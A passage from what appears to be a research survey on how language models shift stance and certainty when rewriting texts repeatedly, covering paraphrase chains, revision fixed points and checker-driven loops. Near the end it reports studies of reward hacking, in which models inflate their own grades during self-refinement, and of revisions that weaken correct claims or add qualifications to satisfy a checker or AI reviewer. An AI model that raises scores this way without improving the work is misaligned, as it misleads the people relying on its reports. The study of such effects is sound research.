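The merged scale is easier, since picking among the five labels at random would score 36% instead of 20%. The average also gives only a fifth of the weight to neutral arguments, GPT-5.4's main weakness. Giving "for", "neutral" and "against" equal weight lowers its score from 92% to 89%.

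About four fifths of GPT-5.4's measured drift disappears when mild and strong positions on the same side are merged, and so does the benefit of the best remedy, third-person reflection with medium reasoning. With that remedy, 91% of arguments kept their side or stayed neutral, slightly fewer than with the default prompts. Fewer arguments switched sides, but neutral ones became less stable. The remedy's gain of 18 percentage points on the five-point scale came from better preserving the difference between mild and strong positions.

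Some of the remaining drift is probably reading error too. Assertion changed only the prompt for the reading step, yet it greatly increased the number of opposing arguments that GPT-4o-mini labelled as supporting. Liu and colleagues also noticed that flips were common when a proposition contained a word like "ban". An argument about the harm casinos do is critical of casinos but supports the proposition "Casinos should be banned", and a model can label the argument's stance on casinos instead of its stance on the proposition.

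Merging the levels makes the measure more reliable but hides many of the changes that matter in a revision. The invented council brief lost a condition and had "may" changed to "will". It still favoured the charge after both changes, so a three-way label would miss them.

The five-point version can also miss drift when a revision strengthens a position. Suppose a first draft mildly opposes a proposal and the revision strongly opposes it. If the reader already labeled the first draft "disagree strongly", it has no stronger label for the revision, so the comparison shows no drift. With its default prompt, GPT-5.4 would probably miss many such changes between drafts because it tends to choose strong labels. The same tendency exaggerates drift when a draft is compared with an assigned position.

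Models do not always make texts more extreme. Heavy users of a model wrote more neutral essays on money and happiness, and *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI news summaries were less slanted than the articles they summarised. Röttger and colleagues found that models often hedge even when the prompt specifies a side. On 77 of 212 issues, GPT-4o-mini usually included some of the negatives when asked to write about the issue in a positive light.

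### From one pass to successive drafts

A transition matrix can also describe a series of revisions. Each row gives the probability of each position in the next draft, given the position of the current one. The numbers in this example are invented, and the document never turns against the proposal.

| Current draft | Next draft strongly in favour | Next draft mildly in favour | Next draft neutral |
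|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mildly in favour | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A draft that starts mildly in favour has a 30% chance of being strongly in favour after one round. There are three ways to reach that position after two rounds: it can get there at once and stay, remain mild for a round and then strengthen, or become neutral and then jump to strong support, which has probability 0 here. Adding them up gives

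0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45

Doing this for every pair of positions is the same as multiplying the matrix by itself. If *x₀* is a row listing the probabilities for the first draft and *P* is the matrix, the probabilities after *n* rounds are

*xₙ* = *x₀Pⁿ*

After five rounds, the draft that began mildly in favour has a 60% chance of strong support, a 25% chance of mild support and a 15% chance of neutrality. With more rounds, these probabilities settle at about 67%, 22% and 11%. A draft that began neutral settles at the same values, so the original position eventually stops affecting the probabilities.

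The calculation assumes that the next position depends only on the current one. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for repeated rewriting, but it treats the whole sentence as the state, and the model receives only that sentence and a fixed prompt. If the prompt changes between rounds, each round needs its own matrix.

A stance label holds much less information than a sentence. Two drafts can both be labelled mildly in favour when one has a single hedge left and the other has a page of objections, and the next revision is likely to affect them differently. How a draft became mild could therefore help predict its next stance, but the assumption that only the current label matters rules this out. The assumption also fails if the model can see earlier drafts or the user's earlier requests, as it can in most conversations.

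Liu and colleagues tested a single pass from a position to an argument and back to a label. They did not have models revise documents, and they mention longer chains only as future work. Their matrices would suit a chain in which each model receives only the label and writes a new argument from it. In a revision, the model receives the text itself, so it can mislabel the position without changing the text.

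Multiplying the published matrix by itself would therefore count reading errors as changes to the document. With GPT-5.4's average rates, that calculation gives a mildly opposed text about a 2.5% chance of still being mildly opposed after two rounds. But on the one proposition that people checked, all 20 arguments GPT-5.4 wrote from that position were still mildly opposed after the first round.

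## The same text rewritten many times

Researchers test whether a bias builds up over successive drafts by having a model rewrite a text, then rewrite the result, and so on, with no new feedback or evidence. Any change in what the text claims must come from the rewriting. The results of two such experiments from the summer of 2026 seem to conflict. In one, paraphrases of X-ray reports kept growing more certain for five rounds. In the other, a model revising scientific abstracts had almost stopped changing them by the fourth round.

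Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the X-ray experiment in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They measured certainty distortion, a form of stance drift, as the share of rewrites that express a claim with more or less certainty than the source.

### Comparing the certainty of two texts

Five models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as if for *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in plain language for a patient. Half of the X-ray sentences came from those a classifier had rated as uncertain, so hedges are more common in the sample than in ordinary reports.

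GPT-5.4-mini then compared each source with its rewrite, without being told which was which. It wrote out its reasoning and rated which text was more confident on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The researchers ran every comparison in both orders, keeping the weaker answer when both answers favoured the same text and recording a tie when they favoured different texts.

Scoring each text on its own would have missed small changes. One classifier that Belem and colleagues tried gave a finding with the verb "demonstrate" a certainty of 0.989, already so close to the maximum that changing the verb to "definitively prove" raised it only to 0.998. Comparing texts directly also avoids the fixed labels that made mild and strong positions hard to tell apart in the stance experiments.

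The researchers checked the judge against 129 people, who together compared 240 of the pairs. People often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25 out of 1. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore a better guide to the average reader's view than a single reader would be, but the disagreement between people makes that average uncertain.

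A trial with an earlier version of the prompt gives a rough idea of how often the judge errs. The judge correctly identified 91 of 100 intended increases in certainty and 99 of 100 intended decreases. On 100 pairs written to be equally certain, it reported nine increases and four decreases. Some of those 13 differences may have been real, since language models wrote the pairs, but a false-alarm rate near 13% could account for much of the lowest percentages below. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed, followed by the number of increases for every decrease.

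| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
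| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Distortion reached 75% in news rewriting, the task most likely to prompt a change of tone. The same judge found a change in 23.9% of cases when it compared the findings with journalists' own coverage of them, though the journalists were working under different conditions. Most of the models' changes were slight. Counting only rewrites that were "clearly" more or less certain lowers the rates for news to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Even then, four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

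Counting all changes, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it in both fields. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, far fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.4-nano. Unlike those three models, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it.

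The prompt may have caused part of the distortion in the science paraphrases, because it told models to avoid copying phrases from the source. A model following this rule has to replace "may suggest", and few substitutes have exactly the same strength. The prompt for single X-ray sentences had no such rule, and distortion was lower there. But the rule can't explain all of the distortion, because it also applied when models paraphrased whole X-ray reports, and they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of those sentences. Belem and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap between the fields, which is that the models' training data included general scientific claims but no information about the individual patients.

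### A lost hedge in an X-ray report

In one report, a radiologist noted increased empty space behind the breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one of several possible causes. In Qwen3 8B's paraphrase, COPD is the cause.

The report supports only the claim that COPD could explain the empty space, but the paraphrase states as fact that it does. A check for added facts would not find this unsupported claim, because the model created it by removing a word and added no finding, number or diagnosis.

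*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) describes a useful test for such cases, which is to look for a situation that the source allows and the rewrite rules out. If something other than COPD caused the space, the radiologist's sentence would still be correct, but the paraphrase would be false. We can therefore tell that the two sentences make different claims without knowing what is wrong with the patient. A doctor who reads only the paraphrase might start treating COPD without considering the alternatives.

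### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own previous output for five rounds. The judge compared every version with the original sentence, so the results measure accumulated change, not just the change in the latest round.

For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round, and the rates then levelled off. For X-ray sentences, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised it in 20% of sentences after one round and 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain stayed roughly flat for every model, and below 15% for all but Llama.

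Some hedges disappeared in stages. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Someone comparing each version only with the previous one might accept both changes.

The first paraphrase still had the largest effect. The share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose by 20 percentage points in the first round and by an average of 5 in each later round. If every sentence had kept a 20% chance of becoming more certain in each round, and none had gone back, the share after five rounds would have been 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Many X-ray sentences, such as "The right lung is clear", are already certain, which would explain why the real share was lower.

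The difference between the two fields may come from the number of hedges in the source texts. The X-ray sources had 4.84 hedging words per 100, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings, so a paraphrase had more to weaken in each round. Belem and colleagues describe this pattern but do not claim to have shown that it is the cause. The different prompts could also matter. When a prompt forbids copying phrases, the model has to replace most of the wording at once, so changes that would otherwise take several rounds may appear earlier.

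### Instructions and greedy decoding

When the prompts for the scientific findings included instructions to preserve the meaning, not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

The instruction about certainty also removed most of the upward bias. In paraphrases, increases in certainty had been 1.4 times as common as decreases, but with the instruction the two were about equally common. This helps someone averaging over hundreds of sentences but does little for the reader of a single sentence, since two in five still differed from the source in certainty. The instructions were tested only on single rewrites, so whether they would slow the rise over five rounds is unknown.

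The main experiment drew each token at random from the likely candidates. Switching to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, increased distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model. Most of the additional changes were increases in certainty, so random sampling alone does not explain the inflation. Greedy decoding possibly had this effect because the plain statement is often more probable than the hedged one, in which case it would choose the plain statement every time.

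### Revising an abstract ten times

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that keeps revising a text ever stops changing it. They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, ten times each. In every round, the model received the paper's title, the current draft and the same prompt. They instructed it to make the writing clearer and more concise while keeping all claims, methods, results and numbers. They also instructed it to leave good sentences alone and avoid needless synonyms, which is almost the opposite of a rule against copying phrases.

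The researchers measured the size of each revision with edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If *Vₜ* is the draft after *t* revisions, then

*Δₜ* = edits needed to turn *Vₜ* into *Vₜ₊₁* ÷ length of the longer draft

The result is 0 if the drafts are identical and 1 if the revision replaces everything.

A fixed point is a text that a process returns unchanged, so that *Vₜ₊₁* = *Vₜ*. Because a model may keep adjusting commas in an otherwise finished draft, Wu and colleagues also defined an approximate fixed point. A draft reaches one when two revisions in a row each have an edit distance below 0.02 and change the word count by less than 3%. They repeated the experiment at temperature 0, which makes token choice nearly greedy, and added 15 abstracts from 2020 to see whether older writing behaved differently.

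| Abstracts and setting | Reached an approximate fixed point (%) | Average revisions needed | Reached an exact fixed point (%) | Average revisions needed | Unchanged in the tenth revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, default temperature | 100 | 2.42 | 94 | 4.66 | 56 |
| 2025, temperature 0 | 100 | 1.38 | 100 | 2.60 | 92 |
| 2020, temperature 0 | 100 | 1.67 | 100 | 3.00 | 80 |

An abstract that reaches an exact fixed point can still change in a later round. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 28 came back unchanged in the tenth revision. The other 19 had started changing again, because the model samples its output randomly and can return a draft unchanged in one round and edit it in the next. Even at temperature 0, four abstracts changed in the last round after coming back unchanged earlier.

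The average size of the revisions at the default temperature closely follows a decay formula:

*Δₜ* ≈ *Ae*⁻ᵏᵗ + *c*

The fitted constants are *A* = 0.0585, *k* = 0.923 and *c* = 0.0070. The first term shrinks by about 60% per round, since *e*⁻⁰·⁹²³ is 0.397, while *c* stays the same. The first three revisions therefore have these sizes:

*Δ₀* ≈ 0.0585 + 0.0070 = 0.0655

*Δ₁* ≈ 0.0585 × 0.397 + 0.0070 = 0.0302

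*Δ₂* ≈ 0.0585 × 0.397² + 0.0070 = 0.0162

The next two values are 0.0107 and 0.0085, and by the tenth revision only the constant is left. In a 200-word abstract, this means changing about 13 words in the first round, 6 in the second, 3 in the third and one or two in each later round.

The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, the first revision and the tenth revision for ten of the abstracts, to check that the drafts had improved and kept their meaning. It picked the tenth revision every time and gave all versions the top score for technical fidelity.

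### Small steps and distance from the original

These results are a good reason to stop after three or four rounds, but they are weaker evidence that the last draft makes the same claims as the first.

Each *Δₜ* compares a draft only with the one before it. According to the formula, the ten values add up to 0.167, so the final abstract could differ from the original by as much as 17%, or by much less if later revisions undo earlier ones. Wu and colleagues plot how close each draft is to the final one, but their test for a fixed point uses only the changes between consecutive drafts.

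The constant *c* matters more as the number of rounds grows. It never shrinks, so the formula predicts another 0.07 of editing for every ten further revisions. Step sizes don't show whether the model is moving the same comma back and forth or slowly carrying the text away from the original.

Edit distance also weights every word equally. In a 200-word abstract, deleting "not" or changing "may" to "does" produces a distance of 0.005 or less, far below the 0.02 threshold. A revision could therefore reverse an abstract's main result and still count as part of an approximate fixed point.

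Nothing in the experiment suggests that GPT-5.5 did this, but the results of Belem and colleagues are a reason to check. They had their five models paraphrase and summarise 500 whole abstracts from 2020, as well as single sentences. Of the claims in the abstracts that a judge could match between the original and the rewrite, 15% to 25% had changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. However, they did not validate the judge against people, the models were weaker than GPT-5.5, and the summaries were one sentence long, which leaves little room for hedges. GPT-5.5 probably changes certainty less often under strict editing instructions, but nobody has measured this.

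The request for concise writing is another reason for caution, because shorter outputs in the news-rewriting experiment were more likely to express more certainty than the source. Hedges are among the easiest words to cut. But length was not the only cause, since several models still raised certainty in about half of the cases where the rewrite was within one word of the source's length.

### Asking a judge whether the meaning survived

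The check on meaning covered ten short texts. If a quarter of all the trajectories had altered a claim, a random sample of ten would have included none of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). The check also depends on a language model noticing a changed qualifier in a text that differs from the original in other ways.

Kaliutau tested this on 80 passages, making one change to the meaning of each, such as "some streams" to "all streams". In one version of the test, the rest of the passage stayed the same, while in another, a model reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four judges then had to decide whether each new passage preserved the meaning of the original. The correct answer was always no, and the table shows the percentage of times they answered yes.

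| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45 | 79 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 78 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 | 23 | 0 |

Rewording the surrounding text made all four judges more likely to approve the same altered sentence. The judges sometimes identified the change but still approved the passage. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved a passage in which "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" had become "We always mistake familiarity for understanding", and described the change as minor. It had rejected the same change when the rest of the passage was left as it was.

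The checklist listed qualifications, negation, frequency and similar features for judges to check one by one. It removed nearly all false approvals except Gemma's. It may also make judges too strict, since GLM 5.3 Flash with the checklist rejected 8 of 77 passages to which Kaliutau had only added a heading.

The comparison tests more than wording. In a review of 24 of the reworded passages, 20 had a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one. These possible changes gave the judges more reason to reject the passages, so the approvals are harder to justify.

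Most of the original wording survived in GPT-5.5's revised abstracts, so they fall between the two versions of the test. Kaliutau did not test Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge used here, so its perfect fidelity scores may be right. They would be more convincing if the researchers had deliberately altered a few claims in the abstracts to see whether the judge caught them.

### Texts that cycle or never settle

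A model that has to paraphrase in every round can't leave the text unchanged, as GPT-5.5 could with an abstract, and it tends to alternate between versions. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 15 rounds of paraphrasing with eight models and measured the same kind of edit distance. Each paraphrase closely resembled the one from two rounds earlier. The pattern persisted when they changed the prompt, switched between models or raised the temperature, and it also appeared when they asked for polishing instead of paraphrasing.

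If rewriting alternates between two versions of a text, a rule that stops when two consecutive drafts are nearly identical might never stop the process. Comparing each draft with the one from two rounds earlier would reveal the cycle.

A model can settle into a cycle that doesn't include the original text. Geng and colleagues ran 50 rounds of paraphrasing, and in one example Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama 3.1 8B began with the same sentence but settled into alternating between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Llama dropped the narrator's "we" in the first round and never restored it. Someone who saw only the later rounds would conclude that the model preserved the sentence well.

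Those cycles come from greedy decoding on single sentences. With random sampling, the sentences kept changing for longer, and whole paragraphs rarely repeated word for word within 50 rounds, although individual sentences in them did.

Some revision never settles. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes GPT-4o repeatedly improving its own instructions. The instructions stayed between 200 and 300 words, but in each round the model replaced terms and frameworks with equivalent ones. A stable word count therefore doesn't show that the text has stopped changing. The difference from GPT-5.5 may come from the model or the task, but the prompt is an obvious candidate, since Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed their model to change nothing.

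### The telephone game

These experiments adapt the transmission chain, a psychology method that Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932. Each participant reproduces a text or picture received from the previous participant, as in the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) replaced the people with language models.

The experiment used 20 human-written texts and three tasks: rephrasing the text, writing a new one inspired by it, or continuing it. Six models ran each combination of text and task five times, with 50 rounds per run, making 1,800 chains. Programs scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

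The researchers were looking for attractors, values that texts move towards from many different starting points. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* lies between −1 and 1, feeding the final text into another chain of the same kind, and then another, brings the value closer and closer to a fixed point:

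position of the attractor = *I* ÷ (1 − *s*)

strength of the attractor = 1 − |*s*|

For example, suppose that for length, *I* is 600 characters and *s* is 0.4. The attractor is then at 1,000 characters, with a strength of 0.6. A text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 1,400 after one chain and 1,160 after a second. Tsirtsis and colleagues used the same kind of recurrence for the spread of opinions.

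All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. The condition is easy to meet because almost any loss of information about the starting value brings *s* below 1, so an attractor's strength is more informative than its presence. Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing the weakest. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell to nearly zero, regardless of the first text. The attractors' positions also differed between models. For example, GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

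Results from a single round could be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B at first produced less toxic writing than Llama 3 8B, but by the ninth round Llama's was much less toxic.

None of the four properties shows whether a text is still accurate. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy by having models translate 450 English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. They scored each new version by the share of its claims that the original supported, a measure that does not detect omissions.

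Accuracy depended heavily on the language, falling about five times as fast through Thai as through French on news articles. One article originally described a lorry driver fined after slabs fell from the vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, Llama 3.1 8B had turned it into a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. When two models shared the work and each round passed through four languages, the original text supported only about 5% of the rewritten text's claims after ten rounds.

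Rephrasing in English also reduced accuracy, and the decline had not clearly stopped after 100 rounds. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in translation through French dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter prompts also helped. These results suggest that degradation is avoidable, although Mohamed and colleagues conclude that it is not. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

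### Settling on a more certain text

The 2026 work makes endless decay look less likely, at least for short texts. GPT-5.5 was a far stronger model than those in the earlier chains, and its instructions discouraged needless changes. Nobody has tested these advantages separately, so it is unclear how an older model would do with the same prompt, or how GPT-5.5 would do if it had to reword every sentence. Losses in working documents continued for much longer, but each of those edits required the model to reorganise the text.

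Belem and colleagues tracked how certain each sentence was, which studies of earlier chains had not done. In the X-ray chains, a sentence that had become more certain than its source rarely went back, while one that had become less certain was more likely to end up more certain than its source later. This pattern is consistent with an attractor at high certainty, although the researchers did not estimate its position or strength.

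The temperature setting that makes a text settle fastest may also make it settle on a more confident version. GPT-5.5's abstracts settled sooner at temperature 0, and accuracy in the French translation chain held steady near that setting, but greedy decoding increased certainty distortion. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) argues more generally that a fixed point can be stable and fluent without being correct. The X-ray sentence about fluid around the lungs shows how that could happen. Once "could be" has become "are", later rounds have no hedge left to remove, and the text can come back unchanged every time.

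## Revision driven by an automatic checker

Paraphrasing its own output gives a model no information about what is wrong with it. Many working systems supply that information with a checker, which can be an ordinary program or another language model. The model writes a draft, the checker lists its faults, the model revises the draft to fix them, and the checker examines the new version. The loop ends when the checker finds no more faults or the system reaches its limit on rounds. MR DRE's simulated users also based their requests on failed criteria, but the process could stop without a draft having passed.

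*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) sketches such a loop for financial documents. A program extracts the claims from a memo, compares each with the source documents, and returns the refuted and unverified claims to the model with the evidence it found. It then checks the revised claims the same way. The paper does not test this design, but three studies from autumn 2026 ran similar loops and recorded what happened to the drafts.

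### Clinical notes that became more complete

In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 4B write clinical notes from 250 synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. Gemma 3 4B is small enough to run on a single consumer computer, and the researchers had trained it further on 9,250 similar conversations, each paired with a reference note.

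Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the checking. A note passed if it met four conditions:

- the conversation supported at least 90% of its claims, not counting some routine clinical phrasing
- it contained at least 90% of the important facts in the conversation
- it scored at least 0.60 out of 1 for keeping information in the right sections
- it had no unsupported claim that the checker rated critical

If a note failed the automatic check, the model received a list of the faults and revised only the sections that contained them, which is a form of scoped edit.

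Gemma's first drafts passed the checker 26.8% of the time, but 83.2% of its notes passed within five drafts. Among the 183 notes that needed revision, judged completeness rose in 176, by 17.3 points on average, while overlap with the reference note fell in 165.

The researchers measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with or without other words in between. If that series has *L* words, the note has *n* words and the reference has *m*, then

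ROUGE-L = 2*L* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

Suppose a note and its reference each have 100 words and share a series of 54 words. The score is 108 ÷ 200 = 0.54. If a revision adds 20 words of accurate detail that the reference omits, the score falls to 108 ÷ 220 = 0.49, even though the revision removed nothing from the note.

This probably explains much of the fall. The reference notes are selective. On the same checks, they averaged 82.5% for completeness, and about two thirds missed the 90% threshold. To pass, Gemma had to include facts that the references leave out. Its first drafts were also unusually close to the references because it had trained on similar notes, so most changes of wording would lower the score.

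The fall in ROUGE-L is therefore weak evidence that the notes got worse, but it doesn't rule that out. The score would also fall if a revision deleted a useful sentence, and no clinician compared the early and late versions. The rise in completeness is less convincing because the same judge supplied the feedback and scored the result. Some of the rise may also be regression to the mean, because only notes that failed a check entered this group.

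The average score for keeping information in the right section fell from 0.803 to 0.777. The checker measured this, but its threshold was 0.60, so a note that scored 0.80 could get much worse and still pass. In an earlier version of the system, Gemma could rewrite the whole note, and adding missing facts to one section led it to copy treatment plans word for word into the diagnosis.

### Correct claims rewritten into errors

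A checker can also flag faults that do not exist. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measured how often this happens by auditing every claim its checker refuted in the first pass.

The researchers wrote 160 questions based on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. GPT-5.4 answered each one from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split each answer into single claims. It compared the general medical claims with retrieved guideline passages and labelled each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims for up to three rounds. The experiment used four ways of searching the guidelines, with three runs of each, and produced 1,920 final answers.

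The checker marked 606 claims as refuted in the first pass, but only 284 (47%) were false. Another 235 agreed with the guideline, so the checker was wrong about them. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to another source and 37 followed a different version of the guideline.

Many of the 606 claims were repeated across runs. Grouping the repeats leaves 160 distinct claims, which matches the number of questions only by coincidence. The table shows what happened to all of them except the eight that followed a different guideline version.

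| Outcome | False claims (59) | Correct claims, wrongly refuted (75) | Claims correct by another source (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 | 3 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The loop corrected 38 of the 59 false claims (64%). It also introduced errors into 15 of the 75 correct claims that the checker had wrongly refuted. In those cases, GPT-5.4 received a mistaken reason for thinking the claim was wrong and an instruction to fix it.

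Weakening was more common than outright damage. Of the 36 claims that survived only in a weaker form, 28 had originally been correct. This is partly because the loop continues only while the checker labels a claim refuted, so an unverifiable claim passes. In a hypothetical case, an answer says that patients should stop a drug 48 hours before surgery, and the checker wrongly refutes it. The model could revise this to say that some patients may need to stop the drug beforehand, and the loop would end because no passage contradicts the new claim.

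The new sentence is safe, but a doctor can no longer learn from it when to stop the drug. A rubric that required the interval would count this as lost coverage, but the loop counts it as a successful correction. Deleting the sentence would also have satisfied the checker, which examines only the claims that are present. GPT-5.4 weakened the sentence even though the prompt told it to fix the listed problems, keep everything else and avoid hedging.

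The number of wrongly refuted claims is less certain than the number of false ones. A practising internist confirmed the false claims, but the study reports no such check of the wrongly refuted ones. When GPT-5.4 judged the same claims against the same passages, it also refuted 113 of the 235 counted as wrongly refuted. Either the audit accepted some claims it should have rejected, or the two models made the same mistakes.

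### Exact feedback on length and wording

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided checker errors by using only constraints that a program can verify. They tested 19 models on three kinds of task, with 480 tasks of each kind. Length tasks require an exact word count, from 10 to 500, and several given words or phrases. Wording tasks require certain words to appear, often in a particular position or at the end of a sentence. Combined tasks fix the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

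After each failed draft, the program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or delete. The model could revise up to eight times. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the model met every constraint in its initial draft, within four revisions, and within eight.

| Model | Length | Wording | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 / 96.0 / 99.6 | 71.9 / 99.4 / 99.8 | 96.5 / 100 / 100 |
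| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 / 90.6 / 99.0 | 52.9 / 92.3 / 98.8 | 98.5 / 99.2 / 99.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.8 / 42.2 / 68.5 | 46.7 / 57.3 / 58.8 | 85.8 / 99.6 / 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 / 56.5 / 79.4 | 33.3 / 48.1 / 50.8 | 71.3 / 96.9 / 97.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 / 14.0 / 15.6 | 28.3 / 42.5 / 43.3 | 40.6 / 67.7 / 70.6 |

Models started worst on length tasks but gained the most from revision there, and several were still improving near the end. On wording tasks, most models improved early and then stalled. Combined tasks were usually the easiest. Final averages across all 19 models were 42% for length, 47% for wording and 77% for combined tasks. The two strongest models solved nearly everything, so stalling is avoidable in such loops.

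Half of the wording tasks specify both the positions of certain words and the total word count. Inserting one missing word shifts every later word by one place, so a repair can break a requirement the draft already met. This may be why so many models stalled on these tasks, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

Failed runs often returned to drafts that the program had already rejected. An exact copy of an earlier draft appeared in 84.8% of failed runs on length tasks, 78.7% on wording tasks and 90.2% on combined tasks. The last three drafts were identical in about half of the failed runs on length and wording tasks, and in 71% of those on combined tasks. GPT-5.5's abstracts also stopped changing, but the drafts in these failed runs stopped changing while the program was still listing their faults.

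More rounds rarely helped. The researchers continued 144 of the failed runs for up to 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded. They also tried removing the earlier conversation from the model's input once its drafts had started repeating. This made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to write something new in the next round, but its final success rate rose only from 11% to 22%.

Exact feedback identifies what a model must change but doesn't protect the rest of the text. In the length tasks, the program protects only three to five items per text, nearly all single words. A model that must cut 20 words can therefore delete the most important sentence and still pass the check.

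Jiang and colleagues looked for such losses in two models' length tasks, using measures that the revision loop did not use. About 27% of Qwen3.7 Plus's successful drafts failed a check for keeping every named entity, such as a person or place, compared with 3% for Llama 3.1 70B. More than half of each model's successful drafts failed when the researchers also required that contradiction between neighbouring sentences not increase. That requirement is severe because any increase in an automatic scorer's measure of contradiction counted as a failure.

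### Writing for the checker

When a language model judges a draft's quality, revisions can also raise the score by matching the model's preferences. An early demonstration is *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-3.5 graded and revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. Its grades rose well above those of human raters, who saw little improvement after the first revisions and a decline in the last. The researchers call this reward hacking, or raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

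Another instance of GPT-3.5 scored each essay on its own, and its scores were close to the human ones, so the inflation came largely from the revision loop and not simply from how the model scores essays in general. The inflation was smaller when GPT-4 both revised and scored the essays.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) tested models on 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. Each model reviewed a paragraph as a peer reviewer would, revised it to answer its own criticisms, and repeated this twice. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted 11% to 25% of the original claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. When the prompt asked only for polishing, no model retracted more than 0.6% in any round.

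In one case, the authors had written that a network "has better stability properties", but in the revision they "do not claim" this. X-ray reports, however, became more certain when models paraphrased them repeatedly, so the direction of stance drift seems to depend on what the prompt asks for.

In single revisions, two AI reviewers preferred text that answered a reviewer's likely concerns to text that a model had only polished. Removing only the added qualifications from the preferred text lowered its overall score by about 0.8 points out of 10. Four human readers found the more qualified versions of one model's text harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain. A loop that kept whichever draft an AI reviewer scored highest would therefore tend to accumulate qualifications.

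Two doctoral students compared a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers. Both considered 18 of the changes retractions, and of these, both judged 13 warranted and one unnecessary. But of 60 added qualifications, both called 36 redundant.

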